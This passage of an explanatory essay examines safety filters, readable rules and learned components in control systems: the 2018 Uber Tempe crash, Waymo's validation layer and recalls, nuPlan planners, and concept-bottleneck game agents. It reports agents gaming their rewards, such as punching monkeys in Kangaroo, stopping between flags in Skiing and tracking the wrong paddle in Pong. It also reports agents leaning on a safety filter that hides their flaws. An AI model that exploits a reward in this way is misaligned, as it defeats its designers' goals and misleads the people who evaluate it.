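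Success rates can also hide agents' dependence on a safety filter. With another type of filter, Hamilton and colleagues' two-dimensional docking agents succeeded 85 percent of the time with the filter and 83 percent without it. But the filter overrode them in about 242 of the 349 steps in an average attempt, and without it they broke the speed limits in about 155 of 230 steps. Agents trained with a penalty needed about one intervention per attempt and broke the limits about once without the filter. Agents trained with neither the filter nor the penalty also broke the limits about half the time, so the filter probably didn't cause this behavior, but it gave the agents no reason to correct it.

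Some newer work treats reliance on the filter as an advantage. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training and operating an agent with the same filter need not reduce its eventual performance if the filter prevents every violation and restricts the agent no more than necessary. Real filters usually need a margin, like the 8 meters in the braking example, and the agent can still lose performance because of it.

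*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides, and calls it critical to use the same safety filter in training and operation. *FAITH* (2026) found that agents scored worse on their task if they had not trained through the filter. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a controller was meant to go as long as possible between commands to save communication. On three simulated systems, adding a safety filter and a penalty for triggering it made these intervals 1.27 to 1.84 times as long.

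Other evidence suggests that an agent can stop needing its filter. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter* (2025), a study of a drifting car, the filter made heavy corrections early in training and fewer later. The agent's proposals had therefore improved, but only a test without the filter could show whether the agent still needed it.

An agent's dependence on the safety filter is harmless as long as the filter works, but it removes a second layer of protection. Suppose an independent agent makes a dangerous mistake in 1 percent of approaches to an obstacle, and the filter fails in one approach in 1,000. If the failures are unrelated, both happen in one approach in 100,000. An agent that always relies on the filter to brake crashes whenever the filter fails, which is 100 times as often. Designers should therefore penalize filter interventions during training and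 test the agent without the filter in simulation, even if they never plan to remove it.

They should also check that the filter is readable. The filters in *FAITH* and *Turning Safety into Competence* are learned, so an inspector can't verify them by reading a rule, as they could with the stopping-distance formula.

### The goal behind the actions

A filter constrains actions without revealing the goal behind them. Auto GCAS will let a pilot fly to the wrong airfield or attack the wrong target, as long as the aircraft stays clear of the ground. If two learned agents have different goals but propose the same safe maneuvers, the filter treats them the same way.

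If the filter overrides an agent in most steps, training has clearly not taught the agent to respect the constraint. But a low rate of overrides doesn't show that the agent's goal is acceptable, especially if training penalized overrides. The agent may only have learned where the boundary is.

The designers also have to state the constraint in terms of something the system can measure, and a safe action must be available when the agent approaches the limit. A minimum height above the ground meets both conditions, but "do not attack the wrong target" meets neither, because no instrument measures whether a target is the wrong one and no simple controller can undo a strike. Waymo's validation layer for driverless cars and rule checks on robot plans extend the idea to constraints about people and objects, which a learned perception system usually has to detect first.

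## Driverless cars: the 2018 Uber crash and the designs of Waymo and Tesla

A driverless car can follow a rule about pedestrians only if its software has detected them and estimated where they are going. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 meters away.

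The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transportation accidents. Uber gave the NTSB a record of what the software detected, predicted and did, so we can follow the error from one component to the next.

The car was a modified Volvo with eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software combined their data to locate each object and label it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path and adjusted the car's speed and steering if that path crossed the car's. The NTSB doesn't specify which of these steps were learned, but the prediction and braking rules that mattered in this crash were explicit enough for investigators to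 state in a few sentences.

### From detection to impact

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | none | none |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other | stationary | none |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | stationary | none |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the left lane | none |
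| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | stationary | none |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the left lane | none |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane | plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | emergency recognized, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | in the car's lane | alert sounds, plan for gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | operator takes the wheel |

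The car slowed slightly before the emergency because it was approaching an intersection where it was due to turn right, not in response to the woman. The operator, who was supposed to watch the road, braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

### How a changed label erased her movement

The program predicted an object's path from its *tracking history*, the list of places where the sensors had already detected it, and from the typical goal for its label. For example, the program assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary.

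The history depended on the label too. Whenever the label changed, the program stopped using the object's earlier positions. This matters because an object's speed comes from at least two positions:

speed = (x₂ − x₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

Suppose a person walks across a road at 1.4 meters per second. A program that detects her three times, one second apart, at 0, 1.4 and 2.8 meters from the curb, can predict when she will reach the next lane. If it discards the first two positions, it can't calculate her speed from the one that remains. In Tempe, Uber's program discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions each time it changed her label, and then predicted that she would stay where she was.

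When the program kept a label long enough to build up some tracking history, it assumed the wrong goal for the woman. She was walking across both lanes, but the program classified her as a vehicle travelling along the left lane 3.9 seconds before impact, and as a bicycle doing the same at 2.5 seconds.

The perception system never identified the pedestrian correctly, but it detected something in the road at every stage. Someone pushing a bicycle at night is an ambiguous shape, so a classifier will sometimes change its output. In the perception system, a new label meant a revised estimate about the same object, but the prediction program treated it as a new object. This mismatch makes the crash an interface failure, because it caused the system to lose correct information about her movement after ordinary classification errors.

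Labeling the pedestrian correctly might have helped, but less than one would expect, because the software had no crossing goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed, but only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. The crash therefore also involved a missing rule, which someone could have found by reading the list of goals.

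### One second without braking

Uber's engineers had limited how hard the software could brake. They defined an emergency as a situation that required deceleration above 7 meters per second squared, or a change in deceleration faster than 5 meters per second cubed. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators it wanted to avoid violent maneuvers in response to false alarms.

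If the danger remained after one second, the program checked whether braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. If so, it braked; otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

By a rough calculation, the car could have stopped without an emergency if the program had kept its earlier sightings of the woman and used them to predict her path. At about 20 meters per second, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted deceleration, covering about 26 meters in that time. It would have needed another 16 meters to stop, for a total of 42. The car was 42 meters from the point of impact about 2.2 seconds before the crash, and by then the sensors had been detecting the woman for 3.4 seconds.

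At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was only about 22 meters from the pedestrian. Tempe police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road. At that rate, it would have stopped in about 21 meters if the brakes had worked instantly, which real brakes don't. Removing the one-second delay alone would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 to roughly 30 to 35 miles per hour, because of the limit on how quickly braking could increase. The braking limits were therefore at least as important as the better-known delay.

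According to the NTSB, Volvo's simulations showed that its own emergency braking system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the impact speed was below 10 miles per hour. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse. However, a closed-course test by Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom also found that a standard car could avoid a dummy or slow down considerably.

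Uber had disabled that system whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere, and because the brake module could not decide between conflicting commands. Engineers had thus responded to an interface problem by removing a simple safety layer from around a complex controller, the reverse of the Simplex approach.

The designers of the F-16's ground-collision system also worried about false alarms, but their system acts forcefully once a crash is imminent. Uber relied on the human operator to act at that stage, and its software did not alert her when the suppression began.

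### The organization behind the software

According to the NTSB, the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. Records show that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She had looked down toward the center console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before impact and didn't look up until about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

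It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture. The group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. In the fall of 2017, it reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. The group had already found 18 operators breaking its phone policy by reviewing video, yet it rarely checked recordings, and usually only after someone reported a problem.

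Uber also trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, and the operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them. The test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. So people at Uber knew about this hazard, but the company's software had no rule for it.

This weakens the claim that readable rules make a system safe, but it also shows why they are useful. Anyone reviewing the braking logic before the crash could have learned, as investigators did afterward, that the car would not brake hard if it could no longer avoid hitting a person. A company can find such a flaw earlier when the component is readable, but only if someone is responsible for looking.

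Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It removed the braking delay, quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could increase, and allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable crash. It also moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to set priorities between the two braking systems. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. But the new software also classified the woman correctly from 88 meters away, so the simulation doesn't show how much the preserved history alone would have helped.

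### Waymo's learned connections

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, now relies much less on hand-chosen labels to connect the parts of its system. In December 2025, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* described a driving model with three main components:

- A *sensor fusion encoder* combines camera, lidar and radar data over time for fast reactions.
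- A *vision-language model*, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. It might recognize a burning vehicle ahead and signal that the car should turn around, even if the lane is physically clear.
- A *world decoder* takes the results from the other two, predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car.

These components exchange *learned embeddings*, lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training. An embedding can represent an object that resembles both a bicycle and a pedestrian and is moving left, whereas a label forces the object into one category. In principle, this makes a failure like the one in Tempe less likely, because the signal doesn't jump between a few labels. Embeddings can also keep details that no engineer thought to list. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-CEO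 Dmitri Dolgov says that driving has "a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer".

Waymo trains the components end to end, so errors in the final driving decision can change the embeddings. This lets the encoder learn what the decoder needs, but people can't read the embeddings that pass between them. In Tempe, investigators could see the label switch from "vehicle" to "other", and they would have learned much less from a change in a few hundred unlabeled numbers.

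To recover some of that readability, the model also outputs objects, their attributes and road elements as structured data. Waymo uses these outputs to check the car's plans, run simulations and score its driving during training. Engineers can compare the list of objects with a scene whose contents they know to see which objects are missing from the list.

However, the decoder also receives the embeddings, so its decision might not depend on the object list. For example, the list could correctly include a row of traffic cones while the decoder chose a path between them, or it could omit the cones while the car avoided them using information in the embeddings. The list is good evidence of what the system has detected, but weaker evidence of why it chose a path.

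### How much of the validation layer is transparent

Waymo adds a separate onboard *validation layer* that checks every path the driving model proposes against physical constraints and traffic laws. The layer acts as a "hard backstop" when a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* called this layer independent and "non-negotiable" for running driverless cars at scale.

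This resembles a safety filter, but Waymo also describes the layer as "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and reasoning inspired by generative AI. Engineers may be able to read the layer's constraints even if they can't follow the process that applies them.

How much an inspector can check probably varies by rule. A check on stopping distance needs only the car's speed, its braking rate and the distance to an obstacle, so an inspector with those numbers could recalculate the result by hand. "Do not enter a closed lane" is just as easy to read, but to apply it, software must decide whether a few cones, a parked truck and a sign mean the lane is closed. If a neural network makes that decision, the rule depends on a learned definition of "closed", its most important term.

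Waymo's public descriptions don't include the rules, how often the validation layer rejects a path, or what the car does instead. The layer also may not be fully independent of the driving model, since the world decoder produces signals for validating paths, according to Waymo's December post. If the layer relies on those signals, an error in the driving model could both produce a bad path and cause the layer to approve it. A second component that processed the sensor data separately would be less likely to make the same mistake.

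Sha's proof for Simplex therefore doesn't apply to Waymo's layer. The proof requires a trustworthy check of whether the next state is recoverable, and a simple controller that engineers have verified. Waymo's layer may still prevent many crashes, but the evidence for that has to come mainly from testing. We can call the constraints partly transparent based on what Waymo has published, but not the whole layer.

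### Tesla's case against written values

Tesla also used to divide driving into explicit modules. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said at a conference in 2025 that this approach was much easier to debug, "but what we found out was that codifying human values was really difficult". Tesla had scrapped the old code a couple of years earlier and moved to an end-to-end network.

His objection is directed at the very part that hybrid designs are supposed to keep readable. Imagine a delivery van blocking a narrow street. A car that never crosses a solid line will wait behind it indefinitely. If an engineer permits crossing when the other lane is clear, someone has to define "clear", and decide how much delay justifies how much risk. One could write this as a cost to minimize:

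cost = a × delay + b × discomfort + c × risk

The formula is readable, but it doesn't specify the values of a, b and c, which have to give sensible results whether the obstacle is a puddle, a cyclist or a funeral procession. Human drivers constantly make such tradeoffs without being able to state them, and a network can learn from their behavior.

This is a serious argument about everyday judgment, but it doesn't justify rejecting written rules completely. Engineers who train a network on human driving still have to decide whether it should copy rolling stops. Engineers can also set a few strict limits without a full account of human values. The F-16's designers specified when the aircraft must avoid the ground without defining what makes a good flight.

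In its reply, Waymo accepts much of the case for learning. Dragomir Anguelov, one of its research leaders, pointed out that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, and that engineers can train separate modules this way. Waymo has also moved from many specialized models to a few large ones. But Dolgov told Understanding AI that a single network makes it "very easy to get started" but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale, citing speed and spatial accuracy. Separate modules also make the system easier to validate, because engineers know what each one is supposed to do.

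Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, made the stronger claim that pure end-to-end systems can't meet the company's safety requirements. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, he said that even the best models hallucinate and that a car on the road can't refresh and try again. He gave no figures comparing the two designs. Axios also notes that the standards Waymo recommends favor a company with Waymo's long head start.

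Comparing the two fleets wouldn't settle the matter either, because Tesla relies on cameras while Waymo adds lidar, radar and detailed maps. The designs may also be more similar than the marketing suggests. Understanding AI points out that Wayve, another company known for end-to-end driving, includes a "safety expert sub-system" in its diagram, although little is known about how it works.

### Rule-based and learned planners in simulation

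Testing different planners with the same car and the same information gives a cleaner estimate of how much readable planning reduces performance. The nuPlan benchmark does this with scenes from more than a thousand hours of recorded driving in four cities. In its closed-loop tests, the planner controls the simulated car and is scored from 0 to 100 on collisions, progress, comfort and other criteria. Surrounding traffic either replays its recorded movements or reacts to the car.

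In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) tested a planner made almost entirely of written rules. It finds the center of the lane and generates 15 candidate paths by combining five target speeds with three sideways positions. It then simulates each candidate as if other road users kept their current speed and direction, scores the results and follows the best path. It scored 93 with replayed traffic and 92 with reactive traffic, while the learned planners in the comparison scored between about 50 and 73. A version with a small learned correction to the later part of the path won the 2023 nuPlan competition.

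They also found that how closely a planner matched human drivers was a poor guide to how well it drove. A simple network scored 86 for the similarity of its planned paths to those of human drivers, but only about 50 when it controlled the car. The rule-based planner scored 42 for similarity. The learned climate components also had misleadingly good offline scores.

By 2025, learned planners had closed most of the gap. *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents a network that generates paths by gradually removing noise from random ones. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) trains a planner by trial and error, rewarding it for completing the route and penalizing it for infractions.

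| Planner | Standard scenes, replayed traffic | Standard scenes, reactive traffic | Hard scenes, replayed traffic | Hard scenes, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules (Dauner and colleagues) | 93 | 92 | 65 | 75 |
| Diffusion network | 90 | 83 | 76 | 69 |
| Diffusion network plus rule-based refinement | 94 | 93 | 79 | 82 |
| CaRL | 91 | 91 | – | – |

On the standard scenes, the readable planner still did slightly better than the networks alone. On the hard scenes, it scored 11 points lower than the diffusion network when traffic replayed its recorded movements, but 6 points higher when traffic reacted. Adding a rule-based step to the network gave the highest score in every column. This hybrid therefore led the comparison in 2025, though a network that nobody can read produced most of its path.

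CaRL also suggests a partial answer to Elluswamy. Its designers wrote down what they valued in a reward formula short enough to read, but they used it to train the planner instead of running it in the car. An inspector can check the formula, but has to test whether the trained network follows it.

nuPlan gives the planner a list of correctly labeled objects with their positions, so these scores don't reflect the problem that mattered most in Tempe, where the software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian. The reactive traffic also follows a simple car-following rule similar to the one in the rule-based planner, which may help that planner predict it. The results show that readable planning can be competitive when perception is nearly perfect, but not how much performance it gives up on a real street.

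### Waymo's record and its recalls

Waymo's crash record is the largest body of real-world evidence for a driverless car with a separate safety layer. The company calculates that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, November 2026). It puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95 percent (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

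These are the company's own comparisons, but the differences are large enough to make it hard to argue that the design is unsafe overall. They don't measure how much the validation layer contributes, since the cars also have extensive sensors, detailed maps and remote assistance. Injury counts may also miss failures that show up in other evidence, because a car can break an important rule many times without injuring anyone. Several of Waymo's recalls concern failures of this kind.

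A recall of a driverless car usually means a software update. Manufacturers describe the defect in a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and Waymo's filings sometimes show which part failed.

The most informative recall concerns school buses. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that some Waymo cars stopped or began to stop, but then moved off too early. A software feature keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. It had caused no such trouble until an August 2025 release changed how the system predicted the intentions of other road users. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated the car as blocking the bus and moved it out of the way.

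The filing supports the view that this was an interface failure. The older feature began to malfunction when engineers changed the predictions it depended on, much as the physics models became less accurate with a better integrator. But the priorities were also wrong, because getting out of a bus's way should never have outranked staying stopped for its flashing lights, whatever the prediction was. Waymo's update corrected that order.

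The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behavior and no collisions. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update meant to correct the behavior had failed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

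The freeway cases are harder to diagnose. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June as a result. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the defect to cars giving too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" not recognizing the construction zone.

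The "and/or" combines two different faults. If the car failed to recognize the zone, the fault was in perception, and even a perfect rule about closed lanes would not have been triggered. If it recognized the zone but gave more weight to another hazard, the fault was in its priorities. Perception may also have produced a weak or uncertain signal that planning treated as no closure. According to the filing, the Phoenix cars "did not recognize" the closure signs, which suggests a perception fault in those cases. For the Bay Area cars, the filing gives both explanations without separating them, and it leaves the form's field for the cause blank.

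Waymo's remedy addressed both possibilities. The company improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. That last change lets an uncertain detection affect how the car drives, a sensible response to a possible interface problem. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and expanded remote assistance.

All the affected cars had the update by June 29, but the problem returned. Rivers reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. The next day, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide.

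The November recall over closed lanes covers 4,488 vehicles, and at the end of the month Waymo was still working on a permanent fix. For now, it is keeping the cars off freeways. That rule is easy to read and to check against a map, but it reduces performance by ruling out every freeway trip. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the incidents behind the recall, but the state called them an imminent hazard because construction workers were present in the zones.

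These incidents are also evidence about the validation layer. If it checks every path against traffic laws, it either approved the paths into closed lanes or failed to prevent the cars from following them. It may have lacked the relevant rule, received the same incorrect information about the road as the driving model, or allowed an exception for another hazard. It is unclear from the public accounts which of these happened.

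The second November recall concerns intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal, it followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo completed an update on November 6, before it filed the recall.

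The software probably treated the officer's disappearance as the end of the instruction. If so, it may have perceived the scene correctly throughout, detecting first that an officer was signaling and then that no officer was visible. It would have needed a memory that kept "stop" in force until someone canceled it. The failure would then closely resemble the Tempe crash, in which the program discarded data it already had about the woman's movement. But neither account describes the software in enough detail to rule out a misread signal or a badly written rule.

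Waymo could probably settle several of these questions by publishing logs from each incident that show the readable object list, the path the model proposed and the validation layer's decision. A list without the cones would indicate a perception failure. If the list included the cones and the layer still approved the path, investigators would look at the rules or at how the layer received the information.

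## Game-playing agents with readable decisions

A *concept bottleneck* forces an agent to base its decisions on quantities that people have named. A perception stage turns the image into those quantities, such as the height of a ball, and the decision stage receives nothing else:

c = g(x), a = f(c)

Here x is the image, c is the list of named quantities, or *concepts*, and a is the action. In a strict bottleneck, anything missing from c can't affect the action, whereas Waymo's decoder can bypass its readable list of objects.

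*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes successive concept bottleneck agents (SCoBots), which are agents of this kind built for nine Atari video games.

### From the screen to a decision tree

A SCoBot first lists the objects on the screen with their type, size, color, and current and previous positions. Fixed formulas then compute values from this list, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one. An action selector uses these values to choose a joystick move.

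In these experiments, only the action selector learned. It began as a small neural network trained with PPO, a standard algorithm for learning by trial and error. Delfosse and colleagues then *distilled* the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests trained to copy its choices. In the game Skiing, for example, one path through the tree steers right when the skier is more than 15 pixels from the left flag.

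A tree that studies only the network's own games never sees the situations that its own mistakes lead to, much like the climate networks trained offline. The distillation method therefore lets the tree play, records what the network would have done in each state, and retrains the tree on the growing collection. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, found that letting the student play in this way worked better than copying the expert's games alone. The method can also weight each state s by

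w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), with the minimum taken over all actions a

where V(s) is the score the network expects from that state and Q(s, a) is the score it expects after action a. A moment when one wrong move loses the point gets a large weight. If all moves are equally good, the weight is zero.

### Scores against deep agents

Delfosse and colleagues compared SCoBots with ordinary deep agents that learned from pixels, training both for 20 million frames. In the "guided" version of SCoBots, people removed concepts they considered irrelevant and sometimes added a reward. The table also includes deep agents trained for 200 million frames, taken from *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025).

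| Game | SCoBot | Guided SCoBot | Deep agent, 20 million frames | Deep agent, 200 million frames | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 8,588 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 107 | 137 | 102 | 67 | 161 |
| Boxing | 97 | 69 | 90 | 99 | 4 |
| Freeway | 33 | 33 | 34 | 31 | 30 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 13,525 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17 | 18 | 16 | 18 | 15 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 1,836 | 20,182 |
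| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | – | −4,336 |
| Tennis | 2 | 0 | −1 | – | −8 |

With equal training, the SCoBots did about as well as the deep agents or better, except that guidance lowered their scores in Boxing. But the deep agents in Asterix and Kangaroo clearly still had much to learn after 20 million frames. The scores therefore show that a bottleneck can help an agent learn quickly, but it may still limit how well the agent plays after longer training.

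The SCoBots also had better information. Software read the objects almost perfectly from the game's memory, while the deep agents had to find them in the pixels. Delfosse and colleagues tested worse perception by hiding 5 percent of the objects and shifting positions by a few pixels. The neural versions of the SCoBots still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo. The researchers did not report the same test for the decision trees.

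### The wrong paddle

In Pong, the player and a computer opponent move paddles up and down to return a ball. An unguided SCoBot won easily, but its decision tree showed that it was comparing the height of its own paddle with the opponent's and largely ignoring the ball. The game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball, so the heights of that paddle and the ball have a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable signal.

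Ordinary deep agents had the same flaw, and nobody had noticed. Researchers often inspect such agents with importance maps, which highlight the parts of the image that affect a decision. In Pong, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agents seemed to be playing sensibly. When Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent without removing it from the game, both the deep agents and the SCoBots did about as poorly as random play.

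To fix the SCoBot, the researchers deleted the opponent from its list of objects and retrained it. The retrained agent played well whether or not the opponent was visible. A deep agent has no comparable list to delete the opponent from.

Blüml and colleagues later made Pong easier by freezing the opponent whenever the ball was moving toward the agent. Two deep agents' scores fell to −15, from 19 and 18, while a third agent with a more complex network fell only from 9 to 6. The researchers also tested one altered version of each of 15 games. Most of these versions were simplified, and people's scores rose in 13 of them, while the deep agents usually did worse. SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, about 20 percent, but still lost 30 percent or more in six games.

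A readable policy can depend on the wrong thing, just as an opaque one can. The unguided SCoBot was fully readable, but its error would have remained if nobody had read the policy, as the flaws in Uber's braking rules did before the Tempe crash.

The named quantities also help designers state goals. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to rescue a baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys earns more points, so agents stayed on the bottom floor to punch them. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for moving toward the baby, and the guided agent completed the level. In Skiing, they first rewarded the agent for its position relative to the next two flags, but it learned to stop between them, so they added a reward for speed. The first reward was wrong despite being readable, but the mistake was easy to find and correct.

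### Concept leakage

In a SCoBot, a fixed formula computes "distance", so the value always matches its name. With real images, a network usually has to estimate the concepts, and designers often train it together with the decision stage. Training then favors any concept value that improves the decision, even one that doesn't fit the concept's name. As a result, a named quantity can carry information beyond what its name describes, which is called *concept leakage*.

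Suppose a network outputs the probability that a pedestrian is ahead. It might learn to output 0.91 for a pedestrian on a dry road and 0.97 for one on a wet road, and the decision stage might learn to brake earlier at 0.97. An inspector would read both numbers as "almost certainly a pedestrian". If they corrected 0.91 to 1, the car might brake as if the road were wet. The probability label is now unreliable, much as a physical constant is when a network learns part of the known equation.

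*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to round every concept to yes or no before the decision stage receives it. Rounding would remove the difference between 0.91 and 0.97, but also between 0.55 and 0.97, so the decision stage would treat an uncertain pedestrian detection as a certain one. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), leakage is weaker with yes-or-no concepts but still happens. For example, a network could use an irrelevant concept as a code for something else.

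Researchers can also measure leakage with two scores proposed in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025). One measures unintended information about the task, and the other measures unintended information that concepts carry about each other.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) questions whether leakage is harmful. It examines a model with 22 named quantities and 500 unnamed ones, and argues that when the list of concepts is incomplete, the usual measures don't show leaky models to be less interpretable, and that partial explanations are still useful. This seems right for someone who wants a rough idea of why a model made a prediction, but it is less convincing for a safety inspector, who has to rule out other influences on the decision and can hardly do so with 500 unnamed numbers.

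### Pedestrians and red lights

A concept can also have an entirely wrong meaning without causing any errors in training. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call this a *reasoning shortcut*. They study systems in which a network extracts concepts, and written rules then turn those concepts into a decision. The training data usually contain only the correct decisions, without labels for the concepts.

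In one example, a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. The network learns to report every pedestrian as a red light. Engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians.

| Actual scene | Network reports | Car's action | Ambulance's action | Correct action for the ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | neither | go | go | go |
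| Red light only | red light | stop | go | go |
| Pedestrian only | red light | stop | **go** | stop |
| Pedestrian and red light | red light | stop | **go** | stop |

The car is right in all four scenes, so more data of the same kind can't correct the network. The ambulance's rule is also right, and the ambulance follows it exactly. The interface fails because "red light" means different things in the rule and in the network.

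Marconato and colleagues give a formula that counts the ways a network could report the scenes and still fit the training data perfectly. In this example, the network has to report the first scene as "neither", or the car would stop unnecessarily. It can report each of the other three scenes as any of those three, since the rule says "stop" for all of them. That makes 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possibilities, only one of which is correct.

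If the network also trains on the ambulance's decisions, it has to correctly report a red light without a pedestrian, because the car stops for it and the ambulance doesn't. It can report each of the two scenes with a pedestrian as either "pedestrian" or "pedestrian and red light". Only 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 possibilities remain, and the network detects every pedestrian in all of them.

Designers can also make the network detect each concept separately, so that a pedestrian can't affect the output for red lights. In this example, that leaves only the correct reading, provided the training data include pedestrians at green lights. If pedestrians appear only at red lights, the network can ignore them and still be right every time.

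Experiments with handwritten digits gave similar results. Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of system to add two digits, telling them only the correct sum. Even with every pair of digits in the training data, between 83 and 100 percent of the nearly perfect models had learned a shortcut. Making the network read each digit separately reduced this to zero. But when the training data covered only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, systems that read the digits separately still identified almost none of them correctly, though they often got the sums right. In another test with few examples, learning addition and multiplication together raised the score for recognizing digits to at least 98 out of 100.

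Shortcuts can also arise without written rules. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) points out that part of an ordinary network could learn to detect pedestrians and red lights without distinguishing between the two.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts, so that training penalizes the network for classifying a pedestrian as a red light. Marconato and colleagues tested this on images from real driving, with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions. The F1 scores below account for both missed and false detections, and 100 is perfect.

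| Training method | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Correct actions, with a penalty for overusing a few concept values | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Correct actions and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Concept labels only, with the concept network then frozen | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| Concept labels plus extra unnamed quantities | 70.8 | 62.1 |

Labels improved the concepts by 21 points but lowered the action score by about 3 points. Training the concepts separately lowered the action score by almost 7 points and did not make the concepts more accurate. However, it prevents the decision from distorting the concepts, since the network is already frozen when the rules use it. The last method seems to combine the advantages of both, but it isn't a strict bottleneck because its unnamed quantities also feed into the decision.

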